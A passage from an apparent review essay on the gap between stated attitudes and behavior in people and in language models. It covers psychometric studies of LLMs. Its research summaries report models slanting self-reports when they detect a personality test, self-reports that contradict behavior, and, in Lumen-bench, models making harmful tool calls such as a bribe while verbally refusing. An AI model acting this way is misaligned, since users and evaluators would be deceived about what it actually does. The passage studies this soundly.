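Other people keep their intention and still don't act on it. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) lists many ways this can happen. In one experiment, 8 percent of healthy young adults forgot to do something they had intended to do after a delay of five seconds, and 24 percent forgot when the researchers divided their attention. People also plan while calm or well fed and don't anticipate how they will feel when upset or hungry. Some acts also need preparation, so a person can fully intend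 to use a condom but not have one.

People who forget or miss their chance may benefit more from a reminder than from a stronger intention. Psychologists have found that people are much more likely to do what they intend if someone asks them when, where and how they will do it. Peter Gollwitzer calls the resulting plans *implementation intentions*. Across 94 samples, these plans had a medium-to-large effect on whether people achieved their goals. They have helped people take a daily vitamin pill and return to normal activities after surgery.

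### Does a strong attitude work because it is quick or because it lasts?

According to Fazio's MODE model, direct experience and a personal stake, as in the puzzle and exam studies, make attitudes better predictors of behavior by increasing their accessibility, meaning how quickly they come to mind. Several months before the 1984 election, Fazio and Carol Williams asked people about the two candidates and timed their answers. Attitudes predicted votes better among people who had answered quickly.

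But an attitude that comes to mind quickly also tends to last, and its stability alone could explain why it predicts later behavior. To separate the two explanations, Jörg Doll and Ajzen let some people play several video games and gave others only secondhand information about the games. Playing the games made people's attitudes both quicker to come to mind and more stable. Stability better explained why these attitudes predicted behavior well.

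Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, pooled 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants. They used only studies in which people formed attitudes toward something unfamiliar, so that years of past experience could not have produced both the attitude and the behavior. Accessibility (how easily an attitude comes to mind) and stability (how little it changes over time) each strengthened the link between attitude and behavior. They attributed the stronger link after direct experience to accessibility, and linked stability to other factors, such as confidence in the attitude or having heard only one side of the argument.

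Oddly, Ajzen and colleagues, who include Albarracín, cite this meta-analysis as evidence that direct experience works through stability. Its own summary doesn't support that reading, so the dispute over direct experience seems open. The evidence on intentions is clearer. Sheeran and Webb report that an intention's stability affects its link with behavior more than its accessibility or certainty does, and that stability accounts for much of the influence of other factors, including experience.

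The MODE model also doesn't easily explain some of the studies Wicker reviewed. People presumably have strong, accessible attitudes toward their own jobs and labor unions, but those attitudes predicted absenteeism and attendance at union meetings poorly. A mismatch between broad attitudes and single acts explains these results more simply. The model also implies that accessibility matters most when people act without much thought, but according to Ajzen and colleagues, nobody seems to have compared the effect of accessibility on behavior in thoughtful and spontaneous settings.

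Sheeran and Webb describe evidence that intentions predict behavior better as people gain some experience of an act, but worse once the act becomes a habit. For example, someone who has driven the same route to work for ten years may set out on a day off intending to go somewhere else and still turn toward the office.

### How far does behavior move when an intention changes?

All these correlations compare people who already differ in their intentions. Someone who wants to change behavior needs to know what happens when an intention changes. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a program that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group, then measured what both groups did.

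They express the effects as *d*, which is the difference between the averages of the two groups divided by the standard deviation:

*d* = (average of the treated group - average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

By a common convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The programs changed intentions by 0.66 and behavior by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in a program had a stronger intention than 75 percent of the comparison group and did more of the behavior than 64 percent. At the sports center, where weekly visits had a standard deviation of 2.09, a *d* of 0.36 would be a difference of about three-quarters of a visit a week.

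The researchers could not have learned this in advance from correlations between people. People who own running shoes run more than people who don't, but mailing shoes to everyone would produce far fewer runners than the correlation suggests, because most owners bought their shoes after deciding they wanted to run. The same could be true of intentions. People who already exercise tend to say they will exercise, and they may go on exercising out of habit whatever they say. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports an average correlation of .42 between intention and later behavior. In the studies that took past behavior into account, the corresponding figure was .22.

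Sheeran estimated an overall correlation of .53 between intention and behavior from 422 studies. If intentions cause behavior and nothing else connects the two, raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations should raise behavior by about .53 × 0.66, or 0.35 standard deviations. If habit causes both and intentions have no effect of their own, the same change should have no effect on behavior. The correlation across people is .53 in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is true.

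The experiments found a change of 0.36, almost exactly what we would expect if the whole correlation were causal. With a correlation of .42, we would expect 0.28. Intentions therefore look like stronger causes than psychologists often suggest. Correlations from experiments and from ordinary studies measure different things, so the gap between them in Conner and Norman's 2022 review (.08 to .18 in experiments, .40 to .48 in ordinary studies) doesn't show that intentions are much weaker as causes than as predictors. A *d* of 0.36 converts to a correlation of .18, which is the correlation between behavior and being in the treated group. The treatment moved intentions by only two-thirds of a standard deviation, so this correlation would be low even if intentions were a powerful cause.

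Still, the close match may be partly coincidence. A program that strengthens an intention to exercise may also teach people how to exercise or make it easier to start, so some of the 0.36 may come from those changes rather than from intentions. *How Effective are Behavior Change Interventions*, a meta-analysis of 123 programs based on the theory of planned behavior, found an average effect on behavior of 0.50, although the effects on people's beliefs, attitudes and intentions ranged from 0.14 to 0.68. Sniehotta's message about obstacles raised gym attendance without changing intentions.

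Webb and Sheeran also chose experiments that had changed what people said they intended to do, and most of these people had presumably changed their minds. A program that only taught people to tick a higher box could produce the same 0.66 on the questionnaire and no change in behavior. So we can't assume that the ratio of 0.36 to 0.66 holds for other ways of changing answers, such as putting an instruction in a language model's prompt.

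## How does a language model differ from a human respondent?

Conner and Norman could correlate intentions with gym visits because their 392 students differed in both. The students also kept their memories, habits and plans between the questionnaire and the gym. A researcher who gives a language model a questionnaire can't take either for granted.

### What varies

An engineer can correlate scores with behavior across several models or versions of one model. The engineer can also compare items, for example by checking whether the values a model scores highest are the ones it acts on most often. The two kinds of correlation can differ completely, even in the same data.

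Suppose the engineer tests three models under three instructions and records each version's security score, along with how often it checks for a backup in 100 deletions.

| Model | Instruction favoring freedom | No instruction | Instruction favoring security |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Score 2, 19 checks | Score 3, 22 checks | Score 4, 19 checks |
| B | Score 3, 51 checks | Score 4, 48 checks | Score 5, 51 checks |
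| C | Score 4, 79 checks | Score 5, 82 checks | Score 6, 79 checks |

Model A's versions average a score of 3 and 20 checks, model B's average 4 and 50, and model C's average 5 and 80. These averages lie on a straight line, so the correlation across models is 1. Within each model the correlation is 0, because the lowest and highest scores go with the same number of checks. If the engineer pools all nine versions, the correlation is .71, which looks like strong evidence that the questionnaire works.

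The correlation across models is useful for choosing among the three, since the model with the highest score is also the most careful. But it would mislead an engineer who has already chosen model A and wants to make that model more careful. Across models, each extra point on the questionnaire goes with 30 more checks, so we would expect raising model A's score from 3 to 4 to increase its checks from 22 to about 52. Instead, they fall to 19. To judge steering, we need the correlation across steered versions of the same model.

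Real data can show the same split. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models several questionnaires and tasks, and separated differences between models from differences within each one. Models that scored higher on neuroticism took fewer risks in a card game, with a standardized slope of .63 between models. Within models, neuroticism scores and risk-taking were almost unrelated. On a test of stereotyped associations, the slope was -.03 between models but -.63 within them, so versions of a model that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to show more bias.

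Another weakness of correlations between models is that there are few models to compare, whereas psychologists could recruit hundreds of unrelated students. With 11 models, a correlation has to reach about .60 to be statistically significant. Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so 11 models may amount to fewer than 11 independent cases.

Running one model many times does not produce a population either, because its answers can be nearly identical across runs. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) tried to test whether a small open model shows a regularity found in human surveys. For 17 of 18 pairs of questions, the model put nearly all its probability on one answer, which left almost no variation to analyze. Telling it to answer as a survey respondent barely helped, since 7 of 8 pairs were still nearly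 fixed.

Researchers can get more variation by assigning a different persona to each run, but the resulting population still differs from a human one. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a workplace survey using the profiles of real Lithuanian employees. The models used less of the answer scale than the employees did, with a typical spread within one questionnaire of 0.79 points instead of 1.19. On four of seven paths where the human data showed no indirect effect of one measure on another through a third, the models' answers showed a significant one. Formulas fitted to the models' answers predicted real employees' scores worse, on average, than guessing the mean.

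A narrow spread tends to shrink a correlation, while excessive neatness inflates it. A correlation of .40 in a simulated population is therefore hard to compare with the roughly .40 that psychologists find between people's intentions and behavior.

A correlation across values is the least useful kind for judging steering. Most assistants probably score higher on benevolence than on power, and help users more often than they try to dominate them. That alone would produce a positive correlation between scores and behavior in every version of the model, even if the engineer's instruction changed nothing.

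### What connects an answer with an act

A person who answers a questionnaire on Monday and goes to the gym on Thursday has the same body and family on both days, and may remember the questionnaire. Psychologists have found that asking people about a behavior can change how often they do it, so correlations between people's answers and their behavior may partly reflect the effect of being asked.

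Two separate conversations with a language model normally share only the model's parameters and the developer's prompt. If the model's answers in one conversation predict its actions in the other, the parameters, the prompt or both must be responsible. Kocielnik and colleagues call this *common-cause coupling*. In a single conversation, the questionnaire and the model's answers can also influence its actions, because they are still in the text it reads before it acts. They call this *context priming*. A *same-session test* allows both effects, whereas a *separate-session test* rules out priming by the earlier answers. Some of the links between answers and actions that they found in same-session tests disappeared in separate-session tests.

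A person's answers affect one another too. Kang describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Clinton's rating was 50 percent when Gallup asked about him first and 57 percent when it asked about Gore first. Gore's rating was 68 percent when Gallup asked about him first and 60 percent when it asked about Clinton first.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this carry-over in 22 open models, using 120 topics, such as chess, and six yes-or-no questions about each. Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, then asked another question about the same topic. The "Yes" and "No" versions of each conversation differed only in that word, so it must have caused any difference in the second answer. The inserted word changed the probability of a "yes" to the second question by an average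 of between 6 and 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the other.

The direction of the effect is harder to predict. In one version of Mistral 7B, a first "yes" made a second "yes" more likely for 93 percent of the pairs, but in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model it did so for only 19 percent. Some of the reversals may be sensible, since a model that has just called chess a sport has some reason not to call it mainly a hobby. But logic can't explain why the direction changed with the prompt in one of the Qwen models. A first "yes" made a second more likely for 12 percent of the pairs when the model was told to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, and for 81 percent of the same pairs when it was told to answer as a helpful assistant.

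Armstrong also found that removing a single direction from each model's activations left at most 17 percent of the carry-over. In the three cases where Armstrong could compare a model before and after it was trained to follow instructions, the training increased the share of questions on which this direction had the opposite effect. In Mistral 7B, the share rose from 0 to 49 percent. An engineer who measures carry-over in one release of a model therefore can't assume that the next release will behave the same way.

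None of Armstrong's questions concerned the models' own values, and Armstrong, not the models, wrote the first answers. The experiment still gives a good reason not to ask all 40 PVQ-40 items in one conversation. If each answer affects the next, the answers to the security items may agree with one another because the model has read its earlier answers, which would inflate the usual reliability statistics.

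Opening a new conversation for each item avoids this, as does repeating the whole questionnaire in separate conversations if carry-over between items doesn't matter. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends separate sessions, and warns that chat websites may add memory or custom instructions that contaminate the results. *CAPE* (2025) argues for keeping some history, since people do use models in long conversations. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different things. An assistant in ordinary use will have read many messages before it deletes a folder, and those messages will almost never include its answers to a value questionnaire.

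### Noise and the wording of questions

Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between answers and behavior. Suppose each observed score is a true score plus an error, and the errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the true scores. The errors then leave the covariance between answers and behavior unchanged but increase both standard deviations. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, so it shrinks.

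The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from true scores. If a measure has a reliability of .6, the standard deviation of the true scores is √.6 times that of the observed scores. Applying this to both measures gives the formula for *attenuation*:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of answers × reliability of behavior)

With a true correlation of .50 and reliabilities of .6 and .5, the observed correlation is .50 × √.30, or about .27. The questionnaire would appear to explain 7.5 percent of the variance in behavior when the true figure is 25 percent.

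*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) shows how much unreliable ratings of behavior can limit a questionnaire's correlation with them. People rated samples of each model's writing, and the resulting scores had reliabilities of .31 to .62, so even a perfect questionnaire could have correlated with them at only .55 to .78. For verbosity, which covered habits such as adding disclaimers and preambles, the questionnaire and the ratings correlated at .40, or .71 after correction for unreliability. The corrected figure is a rough estimate, because the uncorrected one came from just 25 models and could plausibly be anywhere from -.18 to .70. Correction also doesn't help if a questionnaire has no correlation with behavior, because the corrected value is still zero.

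For people, the formula often justifies some optimism, because the true relation may be stronger than a weak correlation suggests. Models are easier to measure in one respect, because an engineer can easily repeat a question. Contreras asked each model every item 30 times, and the stability of the scores across runs was at least .965. By this standard, the questionnaire was far more reliable than most questionnaires for people.

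But Contreras also measured the same tendencies in a second format, in which models chose among four responses to a short scenario. If both formats measured the same thing, they should have ranked the models in roughly the same order. The average correlation between the two rankings was -.07, so a model's score in one format did not help predict its score in the other, and repeating either format more times would not have changed that.

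Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, separated random noise from this kind of disagreement. They described a customer to six models and asked how much the customer would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make two offers equally good. If a model values one flight at $300 and another at $240, and both cost the same, it should say the price of one would have to change by $60. The models' answers often failed this test by a wide margin, even after the researchers averaged many runs to remove the noise.

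The attenuation formula doesn't cover such disagreements, because it assumes that errors are random. An engineer who calculates reliability from repeated runs might get .97 and conclude that measurement is not a problem. Calculating it from versions of the questionnaire with different wording and answer order is safer. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a study that did this with an anxiety questionnaire and found acceptable reliability in 6 of 12 models. Kang found that even swapping which label stood for "yes" changed several results.

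Setting a model's temperature to zero can make the problem harder to see. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and at zero it takes the most probable one. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that this makes runs almost perfectly consistent, but possibly under the conditions least like ordinary use. It also notes that evidence of a model's reliability does not carry over to new versions.

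The preferences inferred from a model also depend on the length of its answers. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave models everyday moral dilemmas and inferred their preferences among 301 values. In the short format, a model chose one of two actions. In the long format, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it preferred. Preferences from the short answers correlated only weakly with those from the long ones. The long formats did not agree well with each other either, although those with 10 and 20 arguments were closer. Training the models to suit human preferences made their answers modestly more consistent.

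Some of this disagreement may come from the method, since choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks. All the models were also small by current standards. The disagreement is still a concern for the engineer, whose questionnaire collects single numbers while the assistant writes several paragraphs of career advice.

Some changes of format affect the answers less. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave models the same survey in Lithuanian and English, the answers differed by an average of 0.26 points per item, and the two sets correlated at .89.

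### What an answer reflects

Like a person, a language model may give answers that make it look good. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models a personality questionnaire twice, once telling them to answer honestly and once telling them to make a really good impression. Each model answered as 50 invented personas. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction moved all five personality traits in the desirable direction in all nine models. The shifts were about as large as those of people told to fake their answers.

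Okada and colleagues then paired the same statements so that both in a pair were about equally desirable, and asked the models which one fitted better. With no obviously better answer available, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained statistically significant. The paired format recovered the personas' assigned traits somewhat less accurately, partly because it collected 30 answers instead of 60.

The experiment shows that models can slant their answers on request, but it doesn't measure how much they do so unprompted. Other researchers have found that models give more socially desirable answers when they can infer that they are taking a personality test. A constant slant would cancel out in a comparison of scores with and without steering, but a slant that pushed scores to the end of the scale would be a more serious problem. If an unsteered assistant already scores 6 out of 6 on benevolence because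 that is the desirable answer, no instruction can raise the score, however much it changes behavior.

Schwartz's correction adjusts for agreeing with every portrait, but a model that raises its ratings of the kind portraits and lowers its ratings of the power-hungry ones will still look benevolent after the correction.

An honest-looking answer could also fail to describe what the researcher asked about. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied this with models' ratings of their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For each of eight models, they first found directions in the activations that separated, for example, happy responses from sad ones. They call these directions probes. After every turn of a conversation, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9 and compared the rating with the probe's reading before and after the question.

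The probe's reading before the question explained an average of 1 percent of the variance in the ratings, while its reading after the question explained 8.4 percent. Asking the question shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and an unrelated question about the length of the last response shifted it just as much. So the rating seems more closely related to the model's state after it reads the question than to its state during the conversation, which the question was supposed to measure.

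Martorell and Bianchi checked this by intervening at different places in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They pushed its activations along each probe, first toward the low end and then toward the high end, and recorded how many points the rating changed.

| State | Push throughout | Push only before the question | Push from the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | -0.01 | 0.47 |
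| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Pushing the activations only before the question left three of the four ratings almost unchanged. A push limited to the model's last response still moved the probe's reading there by at least nine standard deviations, so the push was not too weak. When the push began with the question, it had most or all of its full effect on the rating.

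The timing experiment covers one small model, and its wellbeing result is shaky because several random directions moved that rating more than the probe did. It also used ratings of moods, and questions about values may work differently. The experiment still matters to an engineer who steers by intervening on activations, because leaving the intervention on during the questionnaire can raise the security score at that moment without showing anything about how the model handled an earlier deletion. If the engineer turns it off before the questionnaire, the score may not reflect a change that did affect the deletion.

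### One instruction can have two effects

When a person's answers and behavior agree, psychologists usually assume that something in the person, such as an attitude, causes both. In a steered model, the steering could produce the agreement by changing the answers and the behavior through different mechanisms.

Suppose a prompt contains two sentences: "You greatly value security. Before you delete anything, look for a backup." Suppose also that the first sentence affects only the assistant's security score, raising it from 4 to 6, while the second affects only the number of backup checks, raising it from 20 to 90 per 100 deletions. An engineer who tests the assistant with and without the whole prompt will see the score and the checks rise together. If the engineer also tests each sentence alone, the correlation between scores and checks across the four conditions will be zero.

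A single sentence could also have two effects, which would be harder to separate. Given the engineer's original instruction about security, a model might raise its score because it recognizes what an item measures, and handle files more carefully because the instruction also mentions safety.

Kocielnik and colleagues found that the same text can affect answers and behavior to very different degrees. Each questionnaire had two versions describing opposite policies, such as relying on one's own judgment or deferring to others when uncertain, and it stayed in the conversation during the task. Measured in standard deviations, switching versions changed behavior about eight times as much as answers in the task about deferring to others. In the test of stereotyped associations, it changed answers about four times as much as behavior. Personas made the models' answers more consistent across conversations,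 but generally didn't make their behavior match those answers.

If the assistant will only delete files under the same two-sentence prompt, the engineer may not care whether there is a shared disposition, because the checks happen either way. The disposition matters when a user asks whether to leave a permanent job. The security score would be 6 whether the assistant had a general preference for security, which should affect that advice, or a rule about backups, which would not.

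## Do general questionnaires predict what language models do?

Since 2025, several research groups have compared language models' questionnaire answers with separate measurements of the models' behavior. Most report that the answers predict behavior poorly. Broad questions usually predict narrow acts poorly in people too, so this result alone doesn't show that models differ from people. It would be more worrying if the answers still predicted behavior poorly when the question and the behavior matched.

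### Broad questions and narrow acts

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* compared 16 models on three tests designed for humans, each paired with an everyday task. To measure sexism, the researchers had models rate statements such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men" and write reference letters for men and women, in which the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words. They also paired a test of racism with recommending neighborhoods to Black and white users, and a questionnaire about morality with giving advice on dilemmas.

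They then ranked the models by test score and by behavior. The two rankings agreed weakly at best, and for sexism and racism they correlated negatively, so models with less prejudiced answers tended to show more prejudice in their behavior. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but praised a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit".

These questions are a poor match for the tasks. A statement about women seeking power doesn't mention letters or applicants, and someone could reject it and still describe a woman as warm. The principle of compatibility would predict a correlation near zero, but it doesn't explain a negative one, which might be due to model size. Within a family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism test but show more bias in their housing recommendations. They may be better at recognizing offensive statements and at recalling which neighborhoods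 people associate with which race. If so, the negative correlation is little evidence of what would happen if an engineer changed one model's score.

Scores on the tests did correlate with one another roughly as they do in people. The correlation between sexism and racism scores was .47, just short of the about .48 needed for statistical significance with 17 models. An engineer who checked only these correlations might have trusted the scores.

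The mismatch is even clearer in *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), which pairs 23 general yes-or-no questions with choices between two options in particular situations. One question asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. The "behavior" paired with it is completing a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he", with no neutral option. Another question asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but in one of its situations a car must hit two people to spare five. The share of answers favoring a principle shifted between question and situation by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but a perfectly consistent person's answers could shift too.

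In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) used tasks closer to those of experimental psychology. They gave 12 models questionnaires about self-regulation and the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism. They then measured risk-taking in a card game, stereotyped associations, two kinds of honesty about confidence, and sycophancy, which here meant changing an answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. They ran each model 27 times, under three ordinary prompts and three temperatures, and tested whether traits and behavior within each model were related in the direction psychologists find in people.

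About 24 percent of the links were statistically significant, and only 52 percent of those went in the direction found in people, where chance would give 50. But 27 runs of one model under ordinary prompts leave little variation for the answers to predict, and the questions were much broader than the tasks. If the true correlation were .13, as Kraus found for people's general attitudes and single acts, a simple analysis of 27 runs would find the right direction only about 74 percent of the time. Several of the smaller models were well below that, at 43 to 50 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64 percent, GPT-4o 68 percent and Qwen3-235B 82 percent, but only the Qwen figure was clearly better than chance.

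Han and colleagues also steered models by giving them an agreeable or a self-regulated persona, then tested whether questionnaire scores or behavior could reveal it. In the comparison they highlight, each extra standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by about 52, while an extra standard deviation of sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. The largest multiplier for sycophancy across three wordings of the persona was about 1.4. The self-regulated persona raised self-reported self-regulation but had no detectable effect on risk-taking.

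Here the prompt changed the score but not the behavior, which is what the engineer with the security instruction should worry about. But an agreeable person doesn't have to give up a moral opinion whenever someone objects, so the experiment would be more convincing if it had measured many kinds of agreeable behavior, as Fishbein and Ajzen did with religious behavior.

### General answers and many acts

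*Knowing But Not Doing* comes closer to that design. It gave the PVQ-40 to ten models and 47 people, and compared their scores with their choices on questions built from 3,000 Reddit posts about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 wrote four actions for each question, each meant to express a different Schwartz value. The models answered up to 15,000 questions and each person answered about 110. The correlation between the ten value scores and how often respondents chose each value's action was .32 for the models and .41 for the people.

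The questionnaire and the behavior are similarly broad, since neither is about one situation. Their correlation is .32, lower than the .61 to .71 that Fishbein and Ajzen reported, but this doesn't show that questionnaires predict models' behavior less well than people's. Fishbein and Ajzen's correlations compare people, while this one compares only ten values. With so few data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about -.4 to .8.

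The choices may also reflect the options more than anyone's values. In one scenario, a separated parent has learned that their three-year-old will meet the other parent's new partner without the discussion the parents had agreed on. One option is to insist on being consulted about all such plans, and another is to propose a meeting to clarify the agreement. The meeting sounds like better advice whatever one values. Across all the scenarios, the choices of any two models correlated at least .99, and the average model's choices correlated .99 with the average person's. A choice that nearly everyone makes reveals little about who holds a value most strongly.

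The models could usually tell which action expressed which value. When asked for the action that matched a named value, four models averaged 88.7 percent correct. They were slightly less accurate when told to act as someone who held the value; the largest drop was 3.9 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So not knowing what the values mean can't explain much of the gap.

Human questionnaires might also predict language models' behavior poorly because they ask about the wrong things. Contreras addressed this possibility by using 300 items about habits that the models actually have, such as refusing too much or adding unrequested disclaimers. The models' answers grouped into five traits. To measure behavior, 25 models answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies, about 12 per model.

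The self-reports correlated only .09 on average with the human ratings, with a plausible upper limit of .18. They failed most clearly on guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests. People rated this trait more reliably than any other, but their ratings correlated -.14 with the self-reports. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the other models did, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies, and their ratings correlated only .13 on average with the self-reports, so the small sample of replies that people rated isn't the main problem.

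One of those correlations, for responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), was much higher. Self-reports correlated .53 with the model judges' ratings but .18 with the human ratings. The difference is barely statistically significant, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. An engineer who used only language models as judges might conclude that this part of the questionnaire predicted behavior.

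Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched questions and behavior even more closely. They reworded 155 items from human questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as statements about giving advice. For example, an item about taking another person's perspective when upset became a recommendation that upset people try this. For each statement they produced about 15 short dilemmas (2,262 in total), each with one course of action that follows the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every dilemma. When the researchers secretly attached the wrong statements to 100 dilemmas, the checkers rejected 87 percent of those.

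Each of 25 models then answered each dilemma 20 times in its own words and had to recommend one of the two actions. The main comparison used only dilemmas that divided human raters, so that obvious right answers would not drive the results. All the models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the midpoint of a rating scale doesn't necessarily correspond to half of a set of dilemmas. The researchers could also have changed the percentage by writing dilemmas in which acting on impulse was more or less tempting. Comparing how models rank avoids this problem, but self-reports often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive or more empathetic advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues also compared statements within each model. When a model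 agreed more strongly with a statement, its advice wasn't reliably more consistent with that statement, and for several traits the relation was negative. They interpret the negative slopes as a sign that no dependable relation exists, not as a stable reversal.

Questionnaires may have failed to predict differences between models partly because the models varied so little. Even on dilemmas that split people evenly, ten models from different series mostly gave the same advice, with agreement never below 83 percent. This similarity can't explain the results within models, because that comparison relied on differences between statements.

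A better explanation may be that the statements leave out what people give up by acting on them. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 advised booking it, while every human rater preferred to wait. A model can agree that people should think before they act without having to weigh that principle against the loss of the trip. Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal found a similar effect in students, who thought about a scholarship fund differently once their own $8 was at stake.

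### Values and refusals in the same situation

Other researchers ask about a value in the same situation where they observe the behavior. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) combined 12 countries with 11 topics to create settings such as health in Nigeria. They asked seven models how far they agreed with each of 56 values in each setting. In a separate task, the models chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that rejected it. The study used 14,784 actions, two for each of 7,392 pairs of value and setting.

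The researchers report "substantial misalignment", mainly on the basis of a statistic called F1:

F1 = 2 × (both disagree) / (2 × (both disagree) + mismatches)

Here "both disagree" is the number of pairs where a model disagreed with the value and chose the action against it. The score is 1 if there are no mismatches, and it excludes pairs where the model agreed with the value and acted on it. Average scores ranged from .18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to .56 for GPT-4o-mini. Yet only 14 to 19 percent of the pairs were mismatches, because the models mostly agreed with the values and chose actions that matched them.

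For GPT-4o-mini, the published figures imply roughly this breakdown:

| Answer about the value | Chose the action for it | Chose the action against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 5,510 | 415 |
| Disagreed | 729 | 740 |

The model chose the action against a value about 50 percent of the time when it had disagreed with the value and 7 percent of the time when it had agreed. Its answers were therefore informative, but they predicted individual choices only about as well as always guessing that the model would choose the action for the value. Predictions based on the answers would have been wrong 1,144 times, compared with about 1,155 times for the constant guess.

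Some mismatches probably arose because the actions did not express their assigned values well. Human annotators judged 88 percent of a small sample to be correct, so about one in eight may have had this problem. One action that counted as endorsing "social power" was delegating tasks and holding a team to deadlines, which a manager who dislikes dominating people might also do. The models also only picked sentences describing actions, such as one that begins "I make decisions for my team", and this is close to filling in a second questionnaire.

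*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* had four models write the advice instead. For each user's problem, a model first marked which of the ten Schwartz values its advice should encourage, discourage or treat neutrally. In separate tasks, it wrote a reply, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning. Both the question and the behavior concerned the same advice to the same user, so they were closely matched. The immediate replies scored between .44 and .48 on a version of F1 averaged over the three labels, compared with about .30 for random labels. These scores are better than chance but not good, although errors by the automated judge must have lowered them all somewhat.

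When the models reasoned before replying, the match got slightly worse in three of the four. GPT-4o's score fell from .45 to .42, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from .48 to .50. GPT-4o often brought up achievement, power or stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of its reply. The researchers call this "pseudo-deliberation", but some of it may be ordinary deliberation. A good adviser might consider a user's chance of promotion and decide that the user's family matters more. Such a reply is counted the same way as one where the model simply loses track of its reasoning.

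The gap between what a model says and what it does is wider when it refuses a request and carries it out anyway. Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), in *Lumen-bench*, gave 30 models a set of ordinary office tools and requests that were plainly wrong, such as setting a hiring filter to show only men. They varied the language, the social pressure and the system prompt across 194,400 trials. In 16,822 trials, the model called a tool that could change something and gave it real content. In 8.57 percent of these, the model made a harmful call and also refused or raised an ethical objection. Qwen3-14B, for example, attempted a bribe while objecting that bribery was illegal.

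This is literal inconsistency, as in LaPiere's study, because the words and the act concern the same request at the same moment. The rate was 50 percent for Llama 4 Scout and 1 percent for GPT-4.1, and three models, including GPT-5.4, made no such calls. The overall rate is uncertain. When one of the researchers checked a sample in Portuguese, a third of the cases the automated judge had put in this category didn't belong there, and the judge had missed others. Correcting for both errors gives 12.9 percent, with a plausible range of 5 to 24 percent. The judge read the model's final text, which could come after the tool call, so in some cases the model may have objected only after acting.

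A written refusal probably still meant, in most cases, that the model made no harmful tool call. The models called no tool in about 91 percent of all trials. Most of these trials were probably refusals, since the models completed 83 percent of a set of comparable harmless requests and so could generally use the tools. If so, only about 1 percent of refusals across the 30 models came with a harmful call. Llama 3.1 8B, however, both refused and made a harmful call in about 600 of 6,480 trials, too often to rely on what it wrote.

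### Which failures does mismatch explain?

The table scores the studies on target, action and context. An element counts as shared if the question named what the behavior involved, or if the question left the element open and the behavior covered many versions of it. Time doesn't distinguish the studies because no questionnaire specified a time.

| Study | Target | Action | Context | Behavior behind each comparison | Multiple choice? |
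|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* | Partly | No | No | One kind of task, repeated | For housing |
| Gu and colleagues | Partly | No | No | A few choices | Yes |
| Han and colleagues | No | No | No | One kind of task, repeated | In part |
| *Knowing But Not Doing* | Yes | Partly | Yes | Thousands of choices | Yes |
| Contreras | Yes | Yes | Yes | Replies to 20 prompts | No |
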